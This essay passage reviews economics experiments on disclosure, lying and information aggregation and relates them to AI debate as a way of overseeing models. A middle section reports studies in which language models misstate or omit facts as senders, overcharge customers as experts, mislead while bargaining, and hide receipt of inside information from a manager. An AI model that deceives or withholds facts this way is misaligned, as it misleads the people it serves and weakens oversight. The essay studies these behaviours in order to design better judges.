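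The two senders in Sheth's game knew different numbers, and each wanted to be the one the receiver chose. Debaters usually argue about the same question and want opposite verdicts. The experiment in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) came closer to this, although its senders could also lie.

In one experiment, 192 students at the University of Trento played 30 rounds online in groups of three. Two senders knew a number between −100 and 100, usually not far from zero, and the receiver had to decide whether it was positive or negative. One sender earned 800 points more if the receiver chose positive, and the other earned 800 more if the receiver chose negative. A sender could report any number in the range but lost about 8.3 points for every unit between the report and the true number. In half the groups, only the first sender could report.

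In principle, the receiver could have learned the answer from one sender alone, though hardly anyone in the experiment played the way this requires. Suppose the receiver chooses positive only if the first sender reports 96 or more. If the number is 10, the sender loses about 717 points by reporting 96 but gains 800 by persuading her, so the sender makes the report. If the number is −10, the same report loses the sender about 883 points, more than the 800 gained, so the sender doesn't make it. The receiver would always choose correctly, although a sender whose true number was below 96 would have to exaggerate to persuade her.

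Receivers chose correctly 72.2 percent of the time with one sender and 74.0 percent with two, and the second sender made no significant difference to their earnings. Receivers did get feedback, since everyone saw the true number after each round. The senders in each group together spent about 182 points a round on lying when both could report, compared with 86 when only one could.

The second sender helped when both reports pointed the same way, and receivers were then right 95 percent of the time. When the reports conflicted, receivers were right only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Together, these figures imply that the reports conflicted in a little under half of rounds. Debaters assigned opposite answers always conflict, so the 49 percent figure is more relevant to debate. It probably overstates the problem somewhat, because senders lied more often when the number was close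 to zero, and those rounds were harder to judge.

Charging senders for lies seems to have helped receivers more than adding an opposing sender did. Albertazzi and colleagues show that if lying were free in this game, the reports would convey nothing in equilibrium and receivers would be right half the time. When lying cost points, receivers did much better than that even with one sender. Senders still misreported the truth when it was against them, by about 13 units on average, paying only about 110 points to try to gain 800.

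Experiments in which senders can lie freely have had mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues review several in which the hidden fact varied along one dimension. Marco Battaglini and colleagues found in 2019 that consulting a second expert did not improve decisions, and William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon found the same. In an earlier experiment, however, Minozzi and Woon observed nearly full revelation when two senders reported at the same time and their own preferences were private.

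Facts with several dimensions can be easier to extract. In a 2015 experiment using such facts, Ernest Lai and colleagues found that two senders conveyed more information than one sender did. Their design was based on the theory that the receiver can rely on each sender for the dimension that sender has no reason to mislead about. For example, the county official might have to decide both which pin to replace and how long to close the bridge. A contractor paid by the day might exaggerate how long the closure must last but be honest about the pin. A trucking company might be honest about the length of the closure if a rival had already settled which pin was at fault. A judge can't rely on two debaters in this way when they disagree about a single yes-or-no answer.

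Competition can also lead to more lies. Albertazzi and colleagues mention a market experiment in which competing sellers lied more often than a single seller did, while buyers became more credulous. Buyers reacted much as Penczynski and colleagues observed, although this time sellers could say anything.

### Why rivalry helped in one experiment and not in the others

Sheth found that receivers gained from competition, Penczynski and colleagues found that the gain was offset, and Albertazzi and colleagues found no significant gain. The results probably differ largely because of how much each message left for the receiver to work out. In Sheth's game, senders could only disclose everything or nothing, so each additional report removed a source of error. In Penczynski and colleagues' experiment, a seller who showed six estimates instead of five still chose which six, and the buyer still had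 to correct for that selection. In Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment, any report could be false, so receivers had to judge whether to believe it.

*Revealing good deeds* (Harrs, Rockenbach and Wenner, 2022) reports a result that fits this account, from an experimental market in which producers could reveal how socially responsible their products were. When disclosure was voluntary and free, the market was nearly as socially responsible as when producers had to reveal everything. When the disclosures were imprecise, its social responsibility was well below the full-disclosure level.

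The comparison can't settle what effect the completeness of the evidence has, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. For instance, Sheth's receivers chose between two senders and got no feedback, while Mannheim buyers chose among four and got feedback every round. An experiment that changed only the completeness of the evidence would be a better test.

None of these three experiments tests the strongest theoretical argument for debate either, because none meets Milgrom and Roberts's condition that some informed party be willing and able to correct each wrong decision with proof. In Sheth's game, only the sender who drew a 1 could report it, and that sender had no reason to. Zhang points out that the Mannheim sellers also lacked strongly opposed interests. The Trento senders had opposed interests and the same information, but neither could prove anything. A debate with verified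 quotations could meet the condition if the opponent has found the decisive passage and a quotation is enough to convey it.

Who knows the fact also matters. Albertazzi and colleagues gave both senders the same information to isolate the effect of competition. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues made the opposite choice in laboratory experiments that compared adversarial courtroom procedures, in which the parties present the case and challenge each other, with inquisitorial ones, in which the judge leads the inquiry. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, the parties in these experiments had incomplete and unequal information, and auditors enforced a rule against perjury. A party that embellished or falsified its account forfeited everything it could have earned.

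That penalty is far harsher than the one at Trento, which punished small lies only lightly. It gives parties a strong reason not to lie but leaves them free to withhold. Silence is then the obvious choice for a party with an awkward fact, and an opponent who does not know the fact cannot point out the omission. In the bridge case, only the agent arguing for an open bridge had seen the ultrasonic test. Punishing false statements would not bring that test out unless somebody asked the agent a question it could not truthfully evade.

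### Students and small stakes

Most of the people in these experiments were students, and they earned little. The average payment was $26.60 at Harvard, £12 at Nottingham and about €12 at Trento. With payments this small, they may not have tried very hard.

Jin and colleagues tested whether higher stakes would reduce this mistake by having some subjects play one more round at ten times the usual rate. Receivers lost about as large a share of their possible earnings as before, although senders' losses did change significantly. The mistake therefore doesn't look like carelessness that a bit more money would correct. But an ordinary round was worth at most 44 cents to these receivers and the high-stakes round at most $4.40, so the result is little evidence of how an official would behave when their career depends on the answer.

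Professionals may also behave differently from students because they have more experience, often decide in groups, and may have to justify their decisions to others. Zhang discusses these objections to using students in experiments on firms and concludes that the limited research so far does not show them to be a badly biased sample.

Similar patterns appear outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that lower-ranked business schools are less likely to display their rankings on their websites, and that studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release. Moviegoers do not seem to fully allow for this. Benndorf and colleagues add that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat products carried them but fattier ones often did not. People in these markets spend their own money and have plenty of practice, but like the receivers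 without feedback, they seldom learn exactly what a seller left out.

Receivers in the number games had an advantage in interpreting silence that people usually lack. They knew that the sender had a number, what the possible numbers were, how likely each was and which way the sender wanted them to err. A county official who has never heard of ultrasonic testing knows none of this about the missing page. Experience with other bridges might help, but only if someone later told the official what the earlier files had contained.

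## What language models reveal, and what they infer from missing evidence

Researchers have also tested language models as senders, in games much like those students played in the laboratory. Most tests of models as readers have been simpler, with evidence missing but not deliberately hidden.

### One sender, with some claims open to checking

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game called MixTalk, in which one model tries to make a good impression on another. The sender may be selling a used car, applying for a job or filing an insurance claim. It knows the true values, from 0 to 4, of 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver can check half of them, such as how complete a car's service record is, but not the other half, such as how reliable the car will be. A round goes as follows:

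1. Both models read the rules, which describe what each of them wants, how the attributes tend to go together, and what claims and checks cost.
2. The sender states values for as many attributes as it likes, truthfully or not, and adds a short written pitch. It pays for each claim.
3. The receiver chooses checks one at a time, so it can use each result in deciding whether to buy another. It may make at most two to four checks when there are 12 attributes and three to eight when there are 24. Some checks are unreliable.
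4. The receiver estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out.

The receiver earns more for accurate estimates. The sender also earns more for accurate estimates of some attributes, but for others it earns more when the estimate is higher. If a reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender earns nothing from the estimates and still pays for its claims.

Five models played both roles in every pairing, with 90 rounds per pairing for each number of attributes. Nobody can calculate perfect play in a game with open-ended messages, so Mahmud and colleagues compared the receivers with one another. For each round, they took the highest payoff that any of the five earned with the same sender and the same facts, and subtracted the receiver's own payoff. They averaged these shortfalls separately for each sender, and defined a receiver's regret as the largest of its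 averages. Payoffs could range from −1 to 1. Averaged over the two sizes of game, regret was 0.19 for GPT-5 mini, 0.20 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.27 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0.36 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.86 for GPT-4.1 mini.

The table gives results for the 12-attribute game. The first three columns describe the models as senders, with more weight on attributes that matter more to the sender's payoff. The other three describe them as receivers.

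| Model | Left out | Misstated, checkable | Misstated, uncheckable | Accuracy | Spent on checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

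Apart from rounding, a receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus what it spent on checks. The receivers were about equally accurate, so the ranking mostly reflects how much they spent. GPT-4.1 mini's estimates were about as good as anyone's, but it did badly because it bought far more checking than it needed. The same was true with 24 attributes.

A sender in such a game might disclose everything, send the same message whatever the facts (which economists call pooling), or reveal only some facts. Mahmud and colleagues score omissions and misstatements rather than sorting rounds into these outcomes, but on average all five models revealed only part of what they knew. Grok and Kimi came closest to covering everything when there were 12 attributes, though much of what they said was false. With 24 attributes, every model left out at least half by weight, and Gemini left out 77 percent. GPT-4.1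 mini never misstated anything in either game. The models may still have pooled in some rounds. The averages also don't show that the senders were hiding bad news, because stating even a favorable fact may have lowered the sender's net payoff.

Mahmud and colleagues then changed how much the receiver could verify, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and uncheckable, Grok misstated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of any attribute Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped making things up but left out more, keeping to the favorable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic checking and least accurate when it could check nothing. Full verification helped the receiver without producing unravelling, although the cost of claims may explain some of the remaining silence.

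The receivers' estimates also show how they interpreted silence. With 12 attributes, all five models rated omitted attributes slightly lower than they would have expected before reading the message. With 24, when senders left out much more, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini barely lowered their ratings of omitted attributes. This response resembles the laboratory receivers' trust in silent senders, but it may not be a mistake when every claim costs the sender something.

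Finally, Mahmud and colleagues tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. They calculated how often the best receivers checked each kind of claim, and how much they spent, in rounds against successful senders. They put these figures in Grok's prompt, with a spending cap 25 percent above the average. With 12 attributes, Grok's regret fell by 5 percent and its payoff rose by 1 percent. With 24, its regret fell by 24 percent and its payoff rose by 6 percent. The gain came mainly from spending less on checks, by as much as 19 percent, and not from drawing better conclusions. The test also reused the senders' original messages, so the senders could not adapt to a receiver that checked less.

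MixTalk has one sender and one receiver, so it provides little evidence about rivalry between senders. No opponent could point out an omission or tell the receiver which claim to check. Most of the models tested were small or fast versions, much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Experts whose customers cannot judge the diagnosis

MixTalk punishes a sender if the receiver catches it lying. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a market where experts usually profit from dishonesty because customers depend on their diagnosis, as with a doctor or a mechanic. Four copies of GPT-5.1 played experts and four played customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and did not know which. A treatment that cost the expert 2 fixed only small problems, while one that cost 6 fixed both kinds. The experts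 set a price for each treatment. Customers earned 10 minus the price if the treatment worked and lost the price if it didn't. Those who stayed away earned 1.6.

In markets that lasted one round, experts with no stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers stayed away and the market collapsed. Experts told to maximize their own payoff behaved the same way. Those told to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, almost never cheated, though the ones told to care about fairness sometimes gave the expensive treatment unnecessarily. When a rule required experts to solve the problem, all the customers came back, but selfish experts still overcharged them.

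Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market, but the cheating continued. Model experts with no stated objective gave the cheap treatment for 99.8 percent of big problems. In a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck and colleagues with nearly the same design, human experts did so 73 percent of the time. When customers could see which treatment they had received, the human rate fell to 53 percent, but the models' rate stayed at about 100 percent.

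Letting customers recognize experts from earlier rounds reduced the customers' combined earnings over 16 rounds from 160 to 55 when the experts were selfish. The customers could have earned 102 by staying away. When the experts were given no objective, the same change raised combined earnings from 103 to 184.

Customers also failed to infer the experts' motives from their prices. In the one-round market with visible treatments, experts with no stated objective charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, making profits of 2 and 1. Customers should therefore have expected to get the cheap treatment every time and earn 1 on average, less than the 1.6 from staying away, but they all bought. Selfish experts charged 5 and 9, which gave them the same profit on both treatments and no reason to mislead, yet every customer stayed away. The customers were right to do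 so, because those experts often planned to cheat anyway.

The experts in this market competed with each other, and each learned every customer's diagnosis. An honest expert knew enough to expose a dishonest one, but the rules let experts tell customers only their prices. We can therefore learn little about debate from this kind of competition. The effect of the prompts is more relevant, because debaters are usually instructed to win.

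Training for success may have a similar effect. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models bargain in pairs over groceries, with each side's price limit sometimes hidden from the other. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. On a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, agents that knew both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from its deals, it bargained better but less honestly. Each negotiation also involved only one buyer and one seller, with nobody else to correct either of them.

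Models sometimes withhold facts even when they have nothing to gain. In a stock-trading test with neutral payoffs, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found that a Gemma model's preference for denying that it had received inside information was 33 percentage points higher when its manager did not already know. For a Qwen model, the difference was 13 points. Other omissions look more like carelessness. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that failed to mention a restriction before the customer confirmed a cancellation. An opponent that noticed such an omission could help, since the first agent has no reason to resist the correction.

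### Verdicts without the evidence

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Each claim normally came with the fact-checkers' evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims on related topics. In a second version, they removed the evidence and left only the other passages. A careful judge should then usually say there is not enough information.

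The judges were two Qwen 3.5 models, one with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 27 billion. Pavlíček and colleagues compared these judges to a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which an advocate and a challenger each propose quotations that support or refute the claim. A program confirms that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing whether its proposer offered it as support or refutation. The program gives a verdict only if the auditor agrees with the proposer about at least one quotation and the finding passes some further rules.

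| Arrangement | Verdicts without the evidence | Of these, matched the fact-checkers | Correct with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 | 27 | 186 |
| 27B judge | 21 | 17 | 156 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 38 | 28 | 164 |
| Tribunal, 27B auditor and 9B in other roles | 25 | 19 | 153 |

Adding an auditor of the same size reduced unsupported verdicts from 43 to 38 out of 300 claims, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger auditor reduced them to 25, a clear reduction, but using the larger model as the only judge reduced them to 21. The larger model was also more hesitant when the evidence was present, so it got fewer claims right. It seems to have been more cautious in general, and no better at noticing missing evidence.

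Between 63 and 81 percent of the verdicts given without the evidence matched the fact-checkers' verdicts, perhaps because the models remembered the answer or because a passage about another claim happened to be relevant. Others were plainly unfounded. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. The advocate and the challenger both quoted that passage as refuting the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed, but the 27B auditor did not. Nothing rewarded the challenger for opposing the advocate, so this too is weak evidence about real rivalry.

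### When a missing fact means no

Missing evidence sometimes justifies a conclusion. If the county official has every test report on the bridge and none mentions a crack, no test recorded one. But the lack of any mention proves very little if an agent has shown the official only ten of 4,000 pages.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models can tell when missing evidence justifies answering "no." They wrote 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and facts, and differed only in whether the record covered everything the question asked about. For example, a title's absence from a conference's full index shows that no such paper appeared there, but its absence from the top 20 search results does not. When the rule wasn't explained to them, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" from incomplete records 37 percent of the time,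 Claude Haiku 4.5 41 percent and Gemma-4-12B 76 percent.

Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut these rates to 28, 12 and 25 percent. But when only the source type indicated that a record was partial, the models still identified it as partial at most 22 percent of the time. Telling them to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one error with another. Compared with the rule alone, this instruction cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 27 to 13 percent but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13 to 31 percent.

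People in the laboratory were too generous to senders who stayed silent, and these models treated partial records as complete. Either mistake could lead the official to conclude that the pin was sound. But no sender in Min and colleagues' test had chosen what to leave out. A judge in a debate has to notice that the record is partial and also work out why an agent selected those parts.

Marking gaps may help models notice missing evidence. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that models were poor at spotting what had been removed from a text, and did even worse when less was missing. The models improved substantially when placeholders marked the gaps. A list of the pages that an agent read but did not quote might similarly help a model judging a debate.

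Designers can also write rules that make a judge count missing evidence against a proposal. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) paired a GPT-4.1 trader with a risk manager that had to reject any proposal without checkable claims unless it was clearly safe. Among trades just within the risk limits, the manager approved more than 96 percent when the trader could attach such claims and at most 9 percent when it couldn't. Since all of these trades complied with the limits, every rejection was a mistake. A judge that penalizes missing evidence this harshly has to give agents a way to present their evidence, or it will also penalize agents that have nothing to hide.

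## Questions whose answer is divided among several agents

If one agent in the bridge case has the test results and the other has the drawings, neither is knowingly hiding anything, so a penalty for concealment would not help. The agents would first have to combine what they know. Most economic research on when people combine information is about markets, where they reveal what they know by trading and never have to show anyone their evidence.

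### How a price gathers information

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell a security that pays, for example, $1 if a candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. If the price is 40 cents and a trader believes, from private information, that the candidate has a 60 percent chance, she buys, and the price rises. Other traders infer something about what she knows from the rise, combine it with their own information, and trade in turn. She can then infer something about what they know.

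Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, also analyzes a simpler kind of market, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. It works as follows:

1. An automated market maker with no private information posts a first estimate.
2. The traders take turns changing the estimate or leaving it alone, and everyone sees each change.
3. When the truth comes out, each change earns the amount by which it reduced the squared error, or loses the amount by which it increased it.

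Suppose a trader moves the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and she earns 0.20. If it doesn't happen, she loses 0.20. A trader who thinks only about her current turn expects to earn the most by stating her honest estimate. The traders can make money as a group because the market maker in effect pays for their information, and its loss cannot exceed a known limit. Companies including Ford, Chevron and General Electric have used such markets.

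### Separable questions

Whether the estimate ends up correct depends on the question and on who knows what. To define the condition, let Ω be the finite set of possible states of the world, and let X(ω) be the correct answer in state ω, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let Πᵢ(ω) be the set of states that agent i cannot rule out when ω is the true state. A question is non-separable if there are probabilities P for the states and a number v such that:

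1. X(ω) differs from v in at least one state that has a positive probability under P.
2. For every agent i and every state ω with a positive probability, agent i's estimate E[X | Πᵢ(ω)] equals v.

A question is non-separable if all the agents can arrive at the same wrong estimate, whatever each has privately seen, even though they could correct it by pooling their information. Otherwise, the question is separable, and the agents cannot all agree while the answer is still open.

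Ostrovsky proved that if the question is separable, the price converges to the correct answer in every equilibrium, whatever probabilities the traders start from. If the question is non-separable, the price fails to converge to the correct answer for some starting probabilities and some equilibrium. The theorem assumes a fixed, finite number of traders who care only about their expected earnings, agree on the starting probabilities, and could work out the true state by pooling their information. It also assumes they can trade an unlimited number of times before the market closes. Traders may hold information back or bluff if they expect to profit later.

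The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who watches the estimates and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the answer was still uncertain, separability would mean that at least one trader had information pointing to a different estimate. That trader could make a worthwhile profit by changing the price, however late it was in the market. In equilibrium no trader passes up such a profit, so the outsider's beliefs can settle only on the truth.

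Many natural questions are separable. In one large class of them, each agent's information can count as a number of points, and the answer never falls as the total rises. An example is "Do most of the inspectors think the bridge is safe?", if each agent knows one inspector's opinion.

### Two agents with one bit each

The smallest examples have two agents who each see the result of one fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. Together they always know the answer to both questions below.

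| Question | Estimate of an agent with a 0 | Estimate of an agent with a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Are both bits 1? | 0 | 1/2 |
| Are the bits equal? | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before anyone trades, the chance that both bits are 1 is 1/4. If the first trader has a 0, she lowers the estimate to 0. If she has a 1, she raises it to 1/2. The second trader can then tell that her bit is 1, so he moves the estimate to 1 if his own bit is 1 and to 0 if it is 0.

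The first trader earns 0.0625 on average for her move. If she had a 1, the second earns 0.25. Each would therefore rather let the other go first, and they may stall. Ostrovsky's theorem still applies, but it guarantees only that the price will eventually reflect both traders' information. Ostrovsky cites a finding by Dimitrov and Sami that when traders' signals are independent and delay carries no penalty, there is usually no equilibrium in which all the information is sure to be revealed in a finite number of turns.

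When two traders each hold one bit and the question is whether the bits are equal, the estimate starts at 1/2 and stays there. The first trader's honest estimate is 1/2 whether she has a 0 or a 1, so the second trader learns nothing from it, and she learns nothing from his for the same reason. Either trader would expect to lose money by moving the estimate. Ostrovsky uses this example, from a 1982 paper by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, to introduce separability.

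Suppose the bridge's deck is under strain only if exactly one end has sunk. One agent has the survey of the east end, and the other has the survey of the west end. If each end is as likely to have sunk as not, neither survey alone is evidence of whether the deck is under strain.

The exact balance matters in theory. If each bit has a 51 percent chance of being 1, an agent with a 1 assigns probability 0.51 to the bits being equal, and an agent with a 0 assigns 0.49, so an honest estimate reveals the agent's bit. Ostrovsky notes that honest announcements would reveal the answer after almost any such small change, but leaves it partly open whether strategic traders would reveal it too. In practice the change may not help much, because the first trader now earns only about 0.0001 for her honest estimate, and a trading cost of 0.001 would be enough to deter her from trading.

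### The same bits in a debate

In a hypothetical debate, one agent argues that the answer is yes and the other that it is no. Each holds one bit, which it can prove to the judge or withhold, and the judge knows this. Each agent's reward is the probability the judge finally assigns to its side.

If the question is whether both bits are 1, each bit clearly favors one side. Showing a 1 immediately helps the yes side by raising the judge's estimated probability of yes from 1/4 to 1/2, while showing a 0 helps the no side by proving that the answer is no. The last two columns of the table show the final probability of yes for two kinds of judge.

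| Yes side's bit | No side's bit | Bits shown | Judge who ignores silence | Judge who reads silence as bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes side's | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Both | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No side's | 0 | 0 |

A judge who correctly infers what an agent's silence means always learns the answer, through the same unravelling that can make a single seller disclose everything. If the judge ignores silence, they favour the correct answer in three of the four cases and are undecided in the fourth.

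If the question is whether the bits are equal, neither bit alone favors either side, so the judge can't infer anything from silence. Suppose the yes side shows its bit. The judge still considers both answers equally likely, but the no side now knows the answer. It shows its own bit if the two differ and stays quiet if they match. A judge who understands this learns the truth, and the yes side is right half the time. Its expected reward is therefore 1/2, the same as if neither side had shown its bit. If disclosure has any drawback, such as using up space under a length limit, silence is the better choice. Rewarding only the winner doesn't change this if the judge tosses a coin when undecided.

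The problem is worse if the judge infers nothing from silence. When the bits match and the no side stays quiet, the judge remains undecided, so the yes side gets 1/2. When the bits differ, the yes side gets nothing. Disclosing first therefore cuts the yes side's expected reward from 1/2 to 1/4 and lets its opponent choose whether to disclose.

Opposed interests don't help here because Milgrom and Roberts's condition requires an agent who can prove the right decision, and neither agent starts out even knowing it. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, calls a security verifiable if some agent always knows its value, and collectively verifiable if the agents' combined knowledge reveals it. The question of whether the two bits are equal is only collectively verifiable. The question of whether both bits are 1 falls in between, because an agent with a 0 knows the answer, but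 neither agent knows it alone when both bits are 1.

The judge could get both agents to reveal their bits by asking for them and ruling against any agent that refuses. In the bridge example, this would work only if the official knew that the surveys exist and that the two ends need comparing.

### Asking for the pieces

Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan give an election version of the equal-bits problem in *Designing Informative Securities* (2012). An Iowa voter knows whether a candidate will win the state's caucus, an early contest for the party's nomination. An analyst in Washington knows whether the candidate will have the same result in the election as in the caucus. Together they know whether the candidate will win the election, but each alone puts the candidate's chances at one half.

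The remedy is to open a second market on the caucus. The voter trades there, and the analyst learns the caucus result from the price and can then trade correctly on the election. In the bridge case, this would mean asking whether each end has sunk before asking about the deck.

Choosing these extra questions is harder when the designer doesn't know who knows what. Chen and colleagues show that a designer may need almost half as many securities as there are possible states to be sure of learning the answer to one yes-or-no question however the information is divided. With 20 relevant yes-or-no facts, there are about a million states, so the designer could need more than 500,000 securities. A single security is enough if the designer knows what each trader can observe and the traders' pooled information identifies the state. That security would look very strange to the traders, but it pays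 a different amount for each combination of observations, so its final price reveals them all.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, find that very few securities are separable under every information structure. The main example is a security that pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest. If traders can also buy information during trading, and the security pays a different amount in every state, the price always reaches the truth once information is cheap enough.

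With fair bits, letting traders buy information would solve the equal-bits problem too. A trader who knew both bits could earn 0.25, so a trader who knew only one would pay 0.10 to see the other. But a question like this has the same answer in several states, and Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that for such questions there can be other starting probabilities at which nobody finds the information worth buying, even at a very low price. Like the trader with fair bits, an AI agent that could read its opponent's documents with little effort would have a reason to look for missing information, as long as it suspected that some was missing.

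### What human traders manage to combine

In *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, Chen and Kwasnica compared a separable question with a non-separable one. They ran 11 sessions at Pennsylvania State University, each with five traders. Each period, every trader privately received a G or a B with equal probability. The security for the separable question paid 150 if most of the traders had a G and 50 otherwise. The security for the non-separable question paid 150 if the number of Gs was odd and 50 if it was even, which extends the equal-bits problem to five people. Traders submitted bids in up to ten rounds per period, and the average bid became the price.

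In theory, the majority security should reach its true value in the second round. A trader with a G should first bid 118.75 and a trader with a B 81.25, so the first price reveals how many Gs there are. The odd-or-even security should stay at 100, because four out of five clues give no information about whether the total is odd.

| | Majority | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error across sessions | 41 | 52 |
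| Periods with a first price within 25 of the truth | 6 of 40 | 4 of 48 |
| Periods with a last price within 25 of the truth | 17 of 40 | 5 of 48 |

The separable question did better, as predicted, but the majority markets were only modestly more accurate than a price stuck at 100, which would have had an error of 50. In 14 of the 40 majority periods, the last price was still more than 50 away from the truth. One reason is that only 13 of the 200 opening bids in these markets were close to what the theory prescribes. People also tended to bid too low, perhaps to buy more cheaply or to avoid risk. Chen and Kwasnica point out that a single trader who miscalculates or bids strategically can stop the price from converging.

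In 1988, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published the best-known experiment on combining information. A security's value depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had occurred. If the state was X, half of the traders learned that it was not Y, and the other half learned that it was not Z. The traders could therefore identify the state only by combining their information.

*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) explains how a trader could work out a security's true value from other traders' bids. Suppose the security is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490, and the true value is 50. Traders who know it isn't 240 value it at 270 on average, and those who know it isn't 490 value it at 145. If anyone knew it wasn't 50, they would pay up to 365. Nobody offers more than 270, so nobody has ruled out 50, and the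 value must be 50. Traders have to infer this from the absence of higher bids, which is much like interpreting an opponent's silence.

Plott and Sunder found that prices did not reveal the state when there was one security and it paid different traders different amounts. Prices did reveal it when the security paid every trader the same, or when traders could trade a separate security for each state, even though payments still differed. Many economists took this as evidence that markets combine information well, although Plott and Sunder had stressed that not all markets do.

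Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful designs with 144 students and four times as much data, and neither worked this time. Prices were no closer to the values implied by everyone's combined information than to those implied by simpler models in which traders learn nothing from each other. By their calculation, someone who was 90 percent sure of the original finding before seeing either experiment should be less than 2 percent sure after seeing both. The single security with equal payments is separable by Ostrovsky's definition, since each clue can count as a number of points. His theorem covers a different trading mechanism, but the failed replication is further evidence that separability is not enough for real people to combine their information.

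Corgnet and colleagues then combined the two changes, using a separate security for each state and the same payments for everyone. In all eight sessions, the late prices were closer to the combined-information values than to those of either simpler model. The average gap ranged from 0.4 to 108, for securities that could pay up to 490 or 525. Each change probably makes prices easier to interpret. Separate securities let a trader see which state others are betting on, and equal payments mean that a high bid must reflect what the bidder knows rather than an unusually large payment that only the bidder would receive. The published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, concludes that people should expect markets to combine information only in limited circumstances.

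Markets can combine divided information even when the traders who hold each half never trade with each other. In *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) put two groups of informed traders in separate markets and added traders who had no private information but could trade in both. In their experiment with 216 students in Shanghai, prices in both markets came to reveal the true state once participants had gained some experience. A debate could include a similar intermediary to question agents holding different documents and look for facts that matter in combination.

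Other experiments have been less encouraging. Galanis and Mikhalishchev cite work by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth, among others, in which traders tended to buy too much information, yet market prices still did not reflect everything they privately knew.

Uncertain odds can also make it harder for agents to combine what they know. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in a draft of *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, had 144 people in Paris predict, in pairs, whether a ball drawn from an urn was red. One member of each pair learned whether the ball was blue, and the other learned whether it was green. If the ball was red, they could know this only by combining their clues. Some pairs knew that the urn held 30 balls of each color. Others knew only that it held 0 to 30 red balls and 20 to 70 each of blue and green.

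Estimates ran from 0 to 100. When the estimate started at 0 and the ball was red, the typical final error was 30 for pairs who knew the mix of balls and 50 for pairs who did not. A very cautious person who thinks there may be no red balls has no reason to raise an estimate of 0, so their partner sees no change and learns nothing. The published version, Galanis and colleagues (2024), confirms that unclear odds can stop a separable security from combining information.

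In the draft's experiment, another 144 people traded a security that was designed to withstand this problem and paid out if the ball was red or green. Not knowing the mix made no significant difference to its accuracy. However, the person who knew whether the ball was blue could always answer this question alone, so people no longer had to combine their clues. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a better security helped them do so.

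### From markets to debates

Traders earn money by making an estimate more accurate, whichever way it moves, while debaters are rewarded for moving the judge toward their own side. If the question is whether both bits are 1, a trader who holds a 0 gains by lowering the estimate, but a debater on the yes side who holds a 0 does better by staying silent. Ostrovsky's guarantee depends on traders being paid for accuracy, so a debate may still go wrong even when the question is separable. In the invented debate about whether both bits are 1, the judge reached the truth every time only if the judge knew how to interpret silence.

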